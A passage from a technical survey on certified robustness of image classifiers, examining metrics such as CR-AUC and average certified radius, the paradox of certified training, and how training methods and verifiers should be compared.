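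Rankings by certified accuracy can also change with $\epsilon$. CAP leads BCP by 0.7 points at 36/255 in the table, but its certified accuracy drops sharply beyond the radius used in training, while BCP's falls almost linearly. BCP has the highest certified accuracy over a wide range of radii. Lee and colleagues therefore consider results over a range more meaningful than results at a single $\epsilon$.

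### The area under the certified accuracy curve

The area under the curve of certified accuracy against $\epsilon$ summarises results over a range of $\epsilon$ in one number. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, call this area CR-AUC and use it to compare the tightness of relaxations. They choose 100 values of $\epsilon$ under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, try to certify the test set at each one, and compute the area with the trapezoidal rule. The values run from 0 to 0.07 for ordinarily trained networks, from 0 to 0.15 for networks trained on PGD attacks of size 0.1, and from 0 to 0.4 for networks trained on PGD attacks of size 0.3.

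The area is also a mean radius, although Jovanović and colleagues do not describe it this way. Let $R_i$ be the certified radius of input $i$, with $R_i = 0$ if the network misclassifies it. Suppose that a certificate that succeeds at one $\epsilon$ also succeeds at every smaller one. Then input $i$ adds $1/n$ to the certified accuracy $A(\epsilon)$ at every $\epsilon$ up to $R_i$, so for $n$ inputs and an upper limit $E$,

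$$\int_0^E A(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \min(R_i, E).$$

The published values must use percentages, since with fractions the area under the curve could not exceed 0.07 on the shortest range. Dividing the values by 100 gives the mean certified radius, with any radius above $E$ counted as $E$.

The next table covers five relaxations on four convolutional networks. DeepZ is the parallel-line relaxation of Weng and colleagues. CROWN uses the same upper line but adapts the lower line to the neuron's interval. CROWN-IBP (R) uses CROWN only for the final bound and takes all earlier intervals from IBP. The hBox relaxation uses constant limits for uncertain ReLUs and treats the others exactly.

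| Relaxation | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, PGD at 0.1 | MNIST, PGD at 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 0.91 | 1.94 | 0.02 |
| hBox | 1.76 | 4.76 | 10.45 | 0.09 |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 4.20 | 8.85 | 0.04 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 9.21 | 20.97 | 0.25 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 9.77 | 22.75 | 0.28 |
| Largest possible value | 7 | 15 | 40 | 7 |

On the ordinary MNIST network, the mean certified radius is 0.0336 with CROWN and 0.0073 with IBP. Within each column, the weights, test images and true boundary distances are the same for every relaxation. An exact verifier would achieve the largest mean radius that any sound method can, and each relaxation falls short of it by its mean loss of radius. Subtracting one relaxation's mean radius from another's cancels the unknown exact value, as it does with two values of $\tau$, so the difference depends only on the bounds.

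This argument doesn't hold for comparisons between columns. CROWN's area is almost seven times as large on the MNIST network trained with PGD at 0.3 as on the ordinary one. The relaxation is the same, but training changed the network and the range of $\epsilon$ is longer. Such comparisons can be misleading. A constant network that always predicted the most common digit would be right on about 11.3% of MNIST images at every $\epsilon$, for an area of 4.5 on the longest range. IBP reaches only 1.94 on the network trained at 0.3, which has an accuracy of 98.2%.

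On the eight networks that Jovanović and colleagues tested, CROWN is always the tightest relaxation, DeepZ the second tightest and IBP the loosest. hBox and CROWN-IBP (R) change places in three of the eight cases, all of them in the table, so the paper's conclusion that relative tightness is consistent across the networks is only partly true. The fixed ranks of CROWN, DeepZ and IBP also hold only for ordinary and adversarial training. On networks trained with IBP, CROWN usually certifies fewer images than IBP does.

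The CIFAR-10 column also shows the limits of the grid. If the 100 values are evenly spaced and include zero, they are about 0.0007 apart. This network is 70% accurate, so the trapezoidal rule would assign an area of 0.025 even to a method that certified nothing at any positive $\epsilon$ tried. IBP's value of 0.02 is therefore compatible with no certificates at any of those positive values, and the values for hBox and CROWN-IBP (R) are not much larger. A finer grid over a shorter range would make the comparison more reliable.

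Like any mean, the area can hide a large gap at a particular radius. On the MNIST network trained at 0.3, CROWN's area is 57% of the largest possible. But at $\epsilon = 0.3$ it certifies only 11.9% of the images, while 91.0% withstand PGD. Most of CROWN's area comes from smaller radii, where it certifies more images. The interval at 0.3 shows the gap but doesn't count the certificates at smaller radii.

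### Average certified radius

Extending the area to all $\epsilon$ gives the average certified radius (ACR), in which misclassified inputs again count as zero:

$$\text{ACR} = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n R(x_i)\,\mathbf 1[\text{the prediction for } x_i \text{ is correct}].$$

ACR is common in research on randomised smoothing, which classifies by majority vote over noisy copies of an input. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, argue that the field should stop using ACR. They found ten conference papers from 2020 to 2024 that trained or designed their own smoothing models and claimed the best results. Seven based the claim on a higher ACR, even though their certified accuracy was not higher at every radius.

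In smoothing, the certified radius is

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A),$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise level, $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution, and $p_A$ the probability that the network assigns a noisy copy to the most likely class. Since $p_A$ is unknown, the method estimates a lower limit from $N$ noisy copies that holds with confidence $1-\alpha$. If all copies receive the same class, this limit is $\alpha^{1/N}$. For the usual values $N = 100{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, no radius can exceed about $3.8\sigma$.

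Sun and colleagues prove that a constant classifier can have an arbitrarily large ACR if $N$ is large enough. On the inputs whose class it predicts, $p_A$ is exactly 1, so the certified radius grows without limit, though very slowly, as $N$ increases. With ten equally common classes and $\sigma = 1$, the constant classifier has an ACR of 0.38 at the usual $N$ and would need about $10^{24}$ copies per input to reach 1. But 0.38 is already a problem, because the network that Sun and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise of this size has an ACR of only 0.534.

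The ranking of two classifiers can also depend on $N$. Sun and colleagues consider two equally common classes, with $\sigma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.001$. One classifier always predicts the same class, and the other classifies every input correctly, with $p_A = 0.9$.

| Noisy copies $N$ | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, $p_A = 0.9$ on every input |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
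| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

With more than 200 copies, the constant classifier still has the higher ACR. At 100,000 copies, its ACR is about 1.9, while the useful classifier's can never exceed $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 1.28$. Yet at a radius of 1, the useful classifier then has a certified accuracy of 100%, compared with 50% for the constant one.

Their other main objection is that ACR rewards improvements on easy inputs far more than on hard ones. The rate at which the radius grows with $p_A$ is

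$$\frac{dR}{dp_A} = \sigma\sqrt{2\pi}\; e^{R^2/(2\sigma^2)},$$

which is $2.5\sigma$ at $p_A = 0.5$ and more than $1{,}000\sigma$ near the largest radius that the usual $N$ allows. Raising $p_A$ from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about $0.7\sigma$, as much as raising it from 0 to 0.76. Below 0.5, an improvement adds nothing at all.

### What a higher average can conceal

To test whether this preference explains past progress, Sun and colleagues modified training with Gaussian noise to concentrate on easy inputs. Partway through training, they discard the images with a low $p_A$. They show the network the remaining images with a large estimated radius more often, and they replace random noise with noise of the same length that an attack has adjusted to make the image harder to classify. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 at $\sigma = 0.5$. CAT-RS is the earlier method with the highest ACR.

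| Training | ACR | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Modified Gaussian | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

The modified method has the highest ACR, but its certified accuracy is below that of CAT-RS at every radius listed up to 0.5. Both methods have lower certified accuracy than plain Gaussian training at radii of 0 and 0.25. The two methods differ little in ACR here, but at $\sigma = 1$ CAT-RS has an ACR of 0.815 and the modified method 0.844, even though the modified method discarded 42% of the training images. On ImageNet, the modified method achieved between 85% and 97% of the best earlier methods' gain in ACR over Gaussian training.

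These experiments show that a higher ACR doesn't necessarily mean better robustness at small radii. Certified accuracy at large radii did improve, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, so the experiments don't show that the gains are worthless. Not every step of their method sacrifices hard inputs. At $\sigma = 0.5$, discarding hard training images without the other two changes raised certified accuracy above the baseline in the same experiment at every radius tested, including zero. Accuracy at radius zero fell below that baseline only when they used the adversarial noise.

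### Averages of deterministic radii

Part of this critique applies only to smoothing. A deterministic certificate uses no sampling, so its average radius cannot depend on $N$, though a time limit or a coarse grid of $\epsilon$ can affect a ranking in a similar way. The steep growth of the radius near $p_A = 1$ is also specific to the smoothing formula. With a global Lipschitz bound, the radius is proportional to the margin, so adding 0.1 to the deciding margin increases the radius by the same amount for every correctly classified input.

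The constant classifier is an even greater problem for deterministic certificates. Its output never changes, so its radius is infinite on every input it classifies correctly, which makes its average radius infinite too. Capping the radii at the greatest possible distance between two images does not help much. For CIFAR-10 that distance is about 55 in the $\ell_2$ norm, which still gives a constant classifier an average radius of 5.5. A much lower cap, as in CR-AUC, limits the effect, but the result then depends on the cap chosen.

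A few large radii can dominate the average even when the classifier is not constant. Suppose one network certifies a radius of 0.2 on each of ten inputs, and another certifies a radius of 3 on one input and nothing on the other nine. The averages are 0.2 and 0.3, but at $\epsilon = 0.1$ the certified accuracies are 100% and 10%.

Sun and colleagues recommend reporting certified accuracy at several radii, as papers on deterministic certified training already do. For smoothing, they also suggest publishing the distribution of $p_A$ over the test set, measured with a large $N$. Others can then calculate the results for a smaller $N$ without running the network again. For example, certifying a radius of 0.5 at $\sigma = 1$ with $N = 100$ and 99% confidence requires a $p_A$ of at least 0.81, which 31.6% of the CIFAR-10 test images reach with Sun and colleagues' network.

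For deterministic certificates, the curve of certified accuracy contains the whole distribution of radii. One network is better at every $\epsilon$ only if its curve never falls below the other's. As a single-number summary, the median radius is less sensitive to outliers than the mean. The median is the $\epsilon$ at which certified accuracy falls to 50%. In the 2020 results for CIFAR-10, it is just below 36/255 for BCP and just above 36/255 for CAP. The median for IBP is zero because that network misclassifies more than half of the images, so a tighter bound could not change it.

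## Comparing certificates of differently trained networks

The certified accuracies in the previous section mostly come from networks trained separately with each method, so they reflect the networks as well as the bounds. Training against a bound changes the weights in ways that make that bound tighter. Tightness figures from different networks therefore can't be compared directly, even if the architecture, the images and $\epsilon$ are the same.

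### How training fits a network to its bound

Certified training tries to raise the worst margin over the outer bound. In terms of the unperturbed margin $M$, the true translation $t^*$ and the slack $s$, this is

$$\hat M = M - t^* - s.$$

Gradient descent can increase $M$, make the network less sensitive, or find weights for which the bound has less slack. The last can happen without changing the function. For example, IBP's interval was twice as wide as the true output range for the linear network that adds $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$. A network with the single hidden unit $x_1$ and an output weight of 2 computes the same function and so has the same ordinary loss, but IBP is exact for it.

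The weight of the certified loss controls how strongly training favours such solutions. When Lee and colleagues lowered its final value in BCP training on CIFAR-10, the gap between certified and PGD accuracy widened from about 10 to 39 points. The table shows these accuracies, with each row averaged over three networks. The initial weight was 0.01 in every row, but other initial weights gave almost the same results. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

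| Final weight of the certified loss | Accuracy (%) | PGD accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Certified share of images that withstand PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.09 | 60.00 | 49.95 | 83% |
| 0.9 | 66.91 | 60.50 | 49.41 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 69.96 | 61.19 | 42.70 | 70% |
| 0.01 | 71.20 | 59.57 | 20.69 | 35% |

The first and last networks are about equally robust to PGD, but BCP certifies more than twice as many images on the first. BCP would therefore look tight on the first network and loose on the last.

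Networks can also adapt to errors in how the bound is computed. Huang and colleagues train with a local Lipschitz constant and estimate the norms of the weight matrices by power iteration. They compared starting each estimate from a random vector with starting it from the vector saved in the previous epoch. All four networks in the table have six convolutional and two fully connected layers.

| Power iteration during training | Accuracy (%) | PGD accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
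|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, 2 steps | 76.7 | 69.0 | 0.5 |
| Random start, 5 steps | 73.7 | 66.8 | 46.0 |
| Random start, 10 steps | 72.0 | 65.8 | 51.6 |
| Saved start, 2 steps | 70.7 | 64.8 | 54.3 |

With a random start and two steps, the estimated norms are too low, so training can produce weight matrices that stretch inputs in directions the estimate misses. The certificates need accurate norms, and with those almost none of the images can be certified. Ranking the networks by PGD accuracy gives the exact reverse of their ranking by certified accuracy.

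A tighter bound may therefore raise certified accuracy only a little on a network trained for another bound. When Huang and colleagues applied their local constant to a finished BCP network, certified accuracy rose from 51.3% to 51.8%, a gain of 0.5 points. On the network they trained with the local constant, certified accuracy is 51.0% with the global constant and 54.3% with the local one, a gain of 3.3 points. The two gains aren't perfectly comparable, because their network also has ReLUs with a learned upper threshold and an extra loss that encourages constant neurons. Even so, fewer of its neurons are constant than in the BCP network. Training seems to have fixed the outputs of the neurons that matter most for the local constant and left others free to vary.

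Brau and colleagues similarly warn that, for Lipschitz networks in general, a better estimate of the Lipschitz constant does not automatically give larger certificates if training did not aim for them. Strictly speaking, using a smaller constant always enlarges the radius of a fixed network with a positive margin, but it may still be too small to be useful.

### Where the gain from a tighter training bound goes

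A network trained with a tighter bound can keep the same certificates while becoming more sensitive. For instance, training with BCP's box led to the 17.2% larger Lipschitz constant mentioned earlier, which covers all layers except the last. Lee and colleagues interpret the increase as a sign of greater capacity, because a strict limit on the global constant restricts the functions a network can represent.

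The increase would hide part of the box's effect in a comparison between networks trained with and without it. Suppose that both networks have the same last layer and that the box removes 45.8% of the ball's translation, which is BCP's average reduction in $\tau$ on CIFAR-10. The BCP network's Lipschitz constant is 1.172 times as large, so its translation is $1.172 \times 0.542 \approx 0.635$ times the ball's translation on the other network. The reduction between networks is then only 36.5%, although the box still removes 45.8% on the BCP network. The 17.2% and 45.8% figures may come from different architectures, so this is only an illustration.

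A tighter training bound does not always lead to a larger global constant. The network that Huang and colleagues trained with the local bound has a smaller global constant than the BCP network but is more accurate on unperturbed images (70.7% against 65.7% in their main comparison). The constant alone is therefore a poor measure of capacity.

Comparing whole trade-off curves is more informative than comparing single networks. Lee and colleagues trained networks for seven target radii, from 30/255 to 42/255, and evaluated all of them at 36/255. Smaller targets gave higher ordinary accuracy. They plotted robust accuracy against ordinary accuracy for BCP, for the same training without the box, and for LMT, and BCP had the best trade-off. Such a plot lets readers compare certified accuracy at equal ordinary accuracy, so a method can't appear better merely because its developers chose a more cautious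 setting.

### The radius used in training

The target radius also affects the shape of the certified accuracy curve. CAP's curve dropped sharply beyond the target, while BCP's declined almost linearly. Lee and colleagues used targets of 36/255 and 72/255 on CIFAR-10, and 1.58 and 2 on MNIST. CAP failed to train a robust MNIST model for the target of 2.

A likely explanation is that the two bounds grow differently with $\epsilon$. The translation of a global Lipschitz bound is proportional to $\epsilon$, so its growth rate is the same below and above the target radius. CAP's slack comes from ReLUs that can be either active or inactive. Training can keep such units few at the target radius, but more units become uncertain beyond it, and their slack widens the intervals in later layers. BCP's box also depends on which units can switch, but its ball limits how loose the bound can become.

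Testing only at the target radius therefore favours CAP, and testing well above it favours BCP. CAP's sharp drop beyond the target radius does not matter if an application needs a certificate only at that radius, but BCP's slower decline is an advantage when the relevant radius is uncertain.

The target need not equal the test radius either. Jovanović and colleagues tuned the target for each relaxation on MNIST, with an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation. For certifying convolutional networks at 0.1, their best results came from training at 0.2 with IBP, DeepZ and CROWN, and at 0.3 with hBox. Of the five relaxations, only CROWN-IBP (R) did best with a target of 0.1. Figures for one method at several test radii may therefore come from different networks.

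### The paradox of certified training

Loose interval bounds often produce networks with higher certified accuracy than tighter relaxations do, even though a tighter bound leaves less slack for training to remove and so ought to be better if training can adapt a network to any bound. Jovanović and colleagues call this the paradox of certified training. They trained networks with each of five relaxations and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. The table lists the relaxations from loosest to tightest, as measured on an ordinarily trained MNIST network. The values are certified accuracies in per cent at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.3 for MNIST and FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), and 8/255 for SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10. "FC" means a fully connected network and "conv." a convolutional one.

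| Relaxation | MNIST, FC | MNIST, conv. | FashionMNIST, FC | FashionMNIST, conv. | SVHN, conv. | CIFAR-10, conv. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 74.0 | 86.8 | 40.4 | 52.0 | 28.9 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 57.0 | 83.7 | 39.6 | 47.1 | 23.6 | 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 70.5 | 75.4 | 41.1 | 40.0 | 27.5 | 24.3 |
| DeepZ | 64.2 | 69.8 | 35.0 | 34.0 | 24.5 | 22.8 |
| CROWN | 57.3 | 70.2 | 30.2 | 31.5 | 23.4 | out of memory |

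IBP has the highest value in five of the six columns. Its lead is clearest for the convolutional networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST, but for the fully connected networks its lead over CROWN-IBP (R) is doubtful. Its 74.0% on MNIST is the best of ten runs with different random seeds, and the mean is 70.7%, almost the same as the 70.5% from the single run of CROWN-IBP (R). Jovanović and colleagues did not repeat the runs for the other relaxations because doing so would have taken too much computation.

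The paradox also depends on the radius. On the fully connected MNIST network, DeepZ beats IBP at 0.1 (92.5% against 89.5%) and at 0.2 (85.1% against 82.4%), and falls behind only at 0.3. On the convolutional network, the two are nearly equal at 0.1, but IBP leads at 0.2. Jovanović and colleagues acknowledge that the paradox rarely appears at small radii. They focus on large radii because these are standard benchmarks and show the differences most clearly.

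Since each network was certified with its own training relaxation, the lower values for the tighter relaxations might only mean that their networks are harder to certify. PGD accuracy partly settles this. On CIFAR-10, it is 25.9% for the hBox network, 28.6% for DeepZ and 28.7% for CROWN-IBP (R), all below the 29.0% that IBP certifies on its own network. No verifier could therefore rank any of the three above the IBP network on these test images. IBP training produced the most robust of the four networks, though its proven lead over DeepZ and CROWN-IBP (R) is less than half a percentage point.

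The SVHN results are less clear. The network trained with CROWN-IBP (R) has a certified accuracy of 27.5% and a PGD accuracy of 37.2%, while the network trained with IBP has a certified accuracy of 28.9% and a PGD accuracy of 30.9%. A stronger verifier might well show that the CROWN-IBP (R) network is more robust. That network is also far more accurate on unperturbed images (65.8% against 41.6%). However, the two networks differ in more than the relaxation, because CROWN-IBP (R) training ended with equal weight on the ordinary and certified losses, while the other methods ended with the certified loss alone.

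### Why tighter relaxations can be harder to train with

For some pairs of relaxations, tightness can't be the direct cause of the worse results. Suppose that one relaxation certifies every input that another does, whatever the weights. With the weights that let the looser relaxation certify the most images, the tighter one certifies at least as many, and its own best weights do at least as well. Jovanović and colleagues conclude that tightness alone would determine the outcome with a perfect optimiser. That optimiser would have to maximise certified accuracy on the images in question, whereas real training minimises cross-entropy on other images. Still, hBox is provably tighter than IBP and did worse in all six columns, which suggests that training with hBox failed to find the better weights that exist.

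Jovanović and colleagues attribute this failure to two properties of the training loss. One is discontinuity, meaning that the bound can jump when a weight changes slightly. Their small example has an input $x$ between −1 and 1 and an adjustable weight $w$. Two hidden units both compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + w)$. One output is the first unit plus 1, and the other is the difference between the units, which is always 0.

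CROWN's lower line for an uncertain ReLU is either zero or the unit's input, depending on whether the interval extends further below zero or above it. In the example, this makes CROWN's lower bound on the first output 1 for $w$ between −1 and 0, but only $w$ for $w$ between 0 and 1. The bound therefore drops from 1 to 0 as $w$ rises past zero. Just above zero, gradient ascent on the bound increases $w$, moving it away from the negative values where the bound is 1.

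For the second output, hBox gives a lower bound of $-(1+w)$ while the ReLUs are uncertain. At $w = 1$ both ReLUs become active, hBox treats them exactly, and the bound jumps from −2 to the true value of 0. But before the jump, a gradient step that raises the bound decreases $w$, moving it away from the value where the bound becomes exact. IBP's lower bound stays at −2 beyond $w = 1$, so it is looser but has no jump.

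The other property is sensitivity. The slopes of DeepZ's lines change with the weights, which makes its bound a curved function of them. In the same example, DeepZ's lower bound on the first output works out as $(1 + w^2)/2$ for $w$ between −1 and 1, although the true minimum is always 1. In deep networks, such dependences multiply. Jovanović and colleagues shift the first layer's weights by an amount $\delta$ and express the final bounds as ratios of polynomials in $\delta$. Their measure of sensitivity is a limit on the degree of these polynomials. It is 1 for IBP and hBox. For DeepZ and CROWN it is

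$$2 \cdot 3^B M^{B+1},$$

where $M$ is the number of units per layer and $B$ is one less than the number of hidden layers. Two hidden layers of 100 units give 60,000. This is only a worst-case limit, and a high degree does little harm if the coefficients are small. IBP's low value also depends on moving one layer at a time, because its bounds contain products of weights from different layers.

By these criteria, hBox is discontinuous, DeepZ is sensitive, and CROWN and CROWN-IBP (R) are both discontinuous and sensitive. IBP is neither, which fits its good results. However, the classification doesn't explain the order of the other relaxations, since CROWN-IBP (R) has both problems but does better than DeepZ in every column. Jovanović and colleagues suggest that the lower degree of CROWN-IBP (R), roughly $2M^{B+1}$, could be the reason.

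The direct evidence that a relaxation's discontinuity and sensitivity harm training is mixed. Gradient descent got stuck at poor solutions on two small random networks, but these were selected from a larger sample because they showed the effect best. A systematic search for modified relaxations with better properties found none that outperformed IBP. Removing a discontinuity or reducing sensitivity usually made the relaxation looser.

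A more controlled experiment loosens IBP in continuous and discontinuous ways. The continuous version widens every interval by a fixed amount $\omega$ at each end before each ReLU layer. The discontinuous versions widen it by an amount that jumps between 0 and $\omega$ as the interval's limits change, so they are always tighter than the continuous version with the same $\omega$. A parameter $F$ sets how closely spaced the jumps are. The table gives the mean certified accuracy of the convolutional MNIST network over four runs.

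| Widening $\omega$ | Continuous | $F = 1$ | $F = 100$ | $F = 1000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 85.4 | 85.8 | 86.1 | 86.1 |
| 1 | 80.0 | 81.8 | 79.9 | 57.0 |
| 2 | 73.4 | 78.3 | 68.0 | 11.3 |

With few jumps, the tighter discontinuous version does better. With many jumps and a large $\omega$, training collapses to 11.3%, which a constant classifier also achieves. This supports the claim that a tighter bound can train a worse network because of its loss. But the experiment also changes the slope between jumps, where the widened limit changes $1 + \omega F$ times as fast as the original one, or 1,001 times as fast for $\omega = 1$ and $F = 1000$. The collapse could come from these steep and misleading gradients as much as from the jumps.

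Sungyoon Lee, Woojin Lee and colleagues had already linked the paradox to the smoothness of the loss in *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples* (2021). Jovanović and colleagues object that the paper's theory assumes a Lipschitz-continuous loss, which excludes hBox, CROWN and CROWN-IBP (R). Both groups agree that a training bound should be easy to optimise as well as tight.

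### Training with more than one bound

Later methods use both loose and tight bounds. The CROWN-IBP defence starts training with the CROWN-IBP (R) relaxation and gradually changes to IBP. Jovanović and colleagues found that this gave higher certified accuracy than IBP alone on CIFAR-10 (30.3% against 29.0%) and on the fully connected MNIST network (77.9% against 74.0%), but slightly lower certified accuracy, 86.6%, on the convolutional MNIST network.

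*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* describes other methods that mix IBP with adversarial training. SABR applies IBP to a small box around an attacked input, TAPS uses IBP for the first layers and PGD for the rest, and MTL-IBP combines an adversarial loss with an IBP loss. These training losses are not guaranteed upper bounds on the worst-case loss, so the certificates must come from a separate, more precise verifier. The tightness of the training bound is therefore a different quantity from the tightness of the certificate.

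### Differences in tuning, losses and architectures

Comparisons of trained networks also depend on how thoroughly each one was trained. On CIFAR-10, Jovanović and colleagues trained for 3,200 epochs with IBP but for 240 with DeepZ and hBox, and used random projections with the latter two to reduce computation. On SVHN, they trained for 2,200 epochs with IBP and 100 with hBox, DeepZ and CROWN, and report that longer training did not help these three. The fairest comparison is on MNIST, where they trained for 200 epochs with every relaxation and tuned each one thoroughly.

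Even on MNIST, small changes to the training settings can alter the ranking. When Jovanović and colleagues doubled the learning rate for the fully connected network, certified accuracy with IBP fell from 74.0% to 61.1%, while CROWN-IBP (R) stayed at about 70%. A different initialisation reduced IBP's result to 61.7%, level with CROWN-IBP (R). They report the same conclusions in all the settings they tried, but for this network the advantage of IBP over CROWN-IBP (R) depends on the settings.

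Results also differ between repeated runs of the same method. For BCP on CIFAR-10 with the seven-layer network, the original paper reports 63.88% accuracy and 49.58% certified accuracy. Its supplement reports about 66.1% and 49.7% to 50.0%, and Huang and colleagues report 64.4% and 50.0%. Differences this large make CAP's 0.7-point lead over BCP in certified accuracy hard to interpret.

The training loss affects certified accuracy even if the Lipschitz bound stays the same. Huang and colleagues combined their local constant with the losses of BCP and of GloRo, a method that trains with a global Lipschitz bound and adds an extra class for inputs that it can't certify. On MNIST at a radius of 1.58, certified accuracy was 55.8% with the GloRo loss and 48.7% with the BCP loss. With the seven-layer network on CIFAR-10, the BCP loss did better, with 53.5% against 49.7% for GloRo. BCP's loss also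 uses the box, so the loss function may not be the only cause of these differences.

Changing the activation function can have a larger effect on certified accuracy than tightening the bound. In 2021, Huang and colleagues listed a certified accuracy for GloRo on the eight-layer CIFAR-10 network of 49.3% with ReLUs and 58.4% with MaxMin units, which output the larger and the smaller of two inputs. Their own method reached 54.3% with ReLUs and 60.7% with MaxMin. A ranking by certified accuracy can therefore reflect the choice of architecture more than the quality of the certificates.

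Mao, Balauca and Vechev point out that papers often use different training schedules and verifiers, and do not tune older methods enough. They created the CTBENCH benchmark to reduce these differences. When they evaluated the methods under comparable conditions, much of the claimed advantage of newer methods over older ones disappeared.

### A grid of networks and verifiers

Applying every verifier to every network separates the effect of the bound from the effect of training. Jovanović and colleagues did this for their MNIST networks. The CROWN and DeepZ columns in their published grid appear to be swapped, because the results for networks certified with the relaxation used to train them match the main results only after the columns are exchanged. The table shows the results for the convolutional networks at a radius of 0.3 with this correction, as percentages of the test images.

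| Training | IBP | hBox | CROWN-IBP (R) | DeepZ | CROWN | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 86.8 | 86.8 | 64.9 | 12.4 | 46.7 | 89.7 |
| hBox | 83.7 | 83.7 | 73.4 | 26.3 | 50.3 | 87.9 |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 0.0 | 0.2 | 75.4 | 59.5 | 67.6 | 84.5 |
| DeepZ | 0.4 | 25.8 | 60.9 | 69.8 | 74.0 | 87.0 |
| CROWN | 0.0 | 0.3 | 55.1 | 65.2 | 70.2 | 84.3 |
| CROWN-IBP defence | 86.6 | 86.6 | 78.0 | 32.8 | 60.3 | 89.1 |

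Each row compares bounds on a fixed network. IBP certifies 86.8% of the images on the IBP-trained network and none on the CROWN-trained one. CROWN is the tightest relaxation on ordinarily trained networks, but on the IBP-trained network it certifies 40 percentage points fewer of the images than IBP. No single order of tightness therefore holds for all six networks.

Papers usually report only the cases in which the verifier matches the training method. Two such results differ in both the bound and the network, and the difference in certified accuracy cannot be uniquely divided between them. For example, switching both training and verification from CROWN to IBP raises certified accuracy from 70.2% to 86.8%. If the bound changes first, accuracy falls to 0%, then rises to 86.8% with the new network. If the network changes first, accuracy falls to 46.7%, then rises to 86.8% with the new bound.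 The apparent effect of the bound is therefore −70.2 points in the first order and +40.1 points in the second.

Comparing networks requires using the same sufficiently strong verifier for all of them. If CROWN were the only verifier, the DeepZ-trained network would seem far better than the IBP-trained one, with 74.0% of images certified against 46.7%. Yet at least 86.8% of the images are robust on the IBP-trained network and at most 87.0% are on the DeepZ-trained one, so the true advantage is at most 0.2 points. A complete verifier with the same long time limit for every network would be better. If that takes too much computation, one can count an image as certified whenever any available sound method certifies it, which gives a certified accuracy at least as high as the highest in each row. The remaining gap to PGD accuracy is at most 2.9 points for the IBP-trained network and 14.1 for the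 CROWN-trained one, so a stronger verifier could raise certified accuracy more on the CROWN-trained network.

One grid is not enough, because the results depend on the radius. At the smaller radius of 0.1, CROWN certifies between 91.2% and 95.1% of the images on all six networks, so the training relaxation hardly seems to matter, but IBP's certified accuracy still ranges from 0% to 94.6%. A good comparison would repeat the grid on the same networks at radii below, at and above the training target. It would also use several targets and random seeds for each training method, tune the methods with similar effort, and include an ordinarily or adversarially trained network, which was trained without any of the bounds.

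Verifiers can also differ in ways unrelated to the relaxation under test. Jovanović and colleagues note that β-CROWN, which optimises its linear bounds, can certify more images in practice than the provably tighter triangle relaxation. This is because β-CROWN also improves the intervals of neurons in earlier layers, whereas such comparisons keep those intervals fixed for the triangle relaxation. If both use the same fixed intervals, β-CROWN's final bounds can't be tighter than the triangle relaxation's. A test of relaxations therefore has to give them the same intermediate intervals, while a test of complete verification tools should let each tool compute its own.
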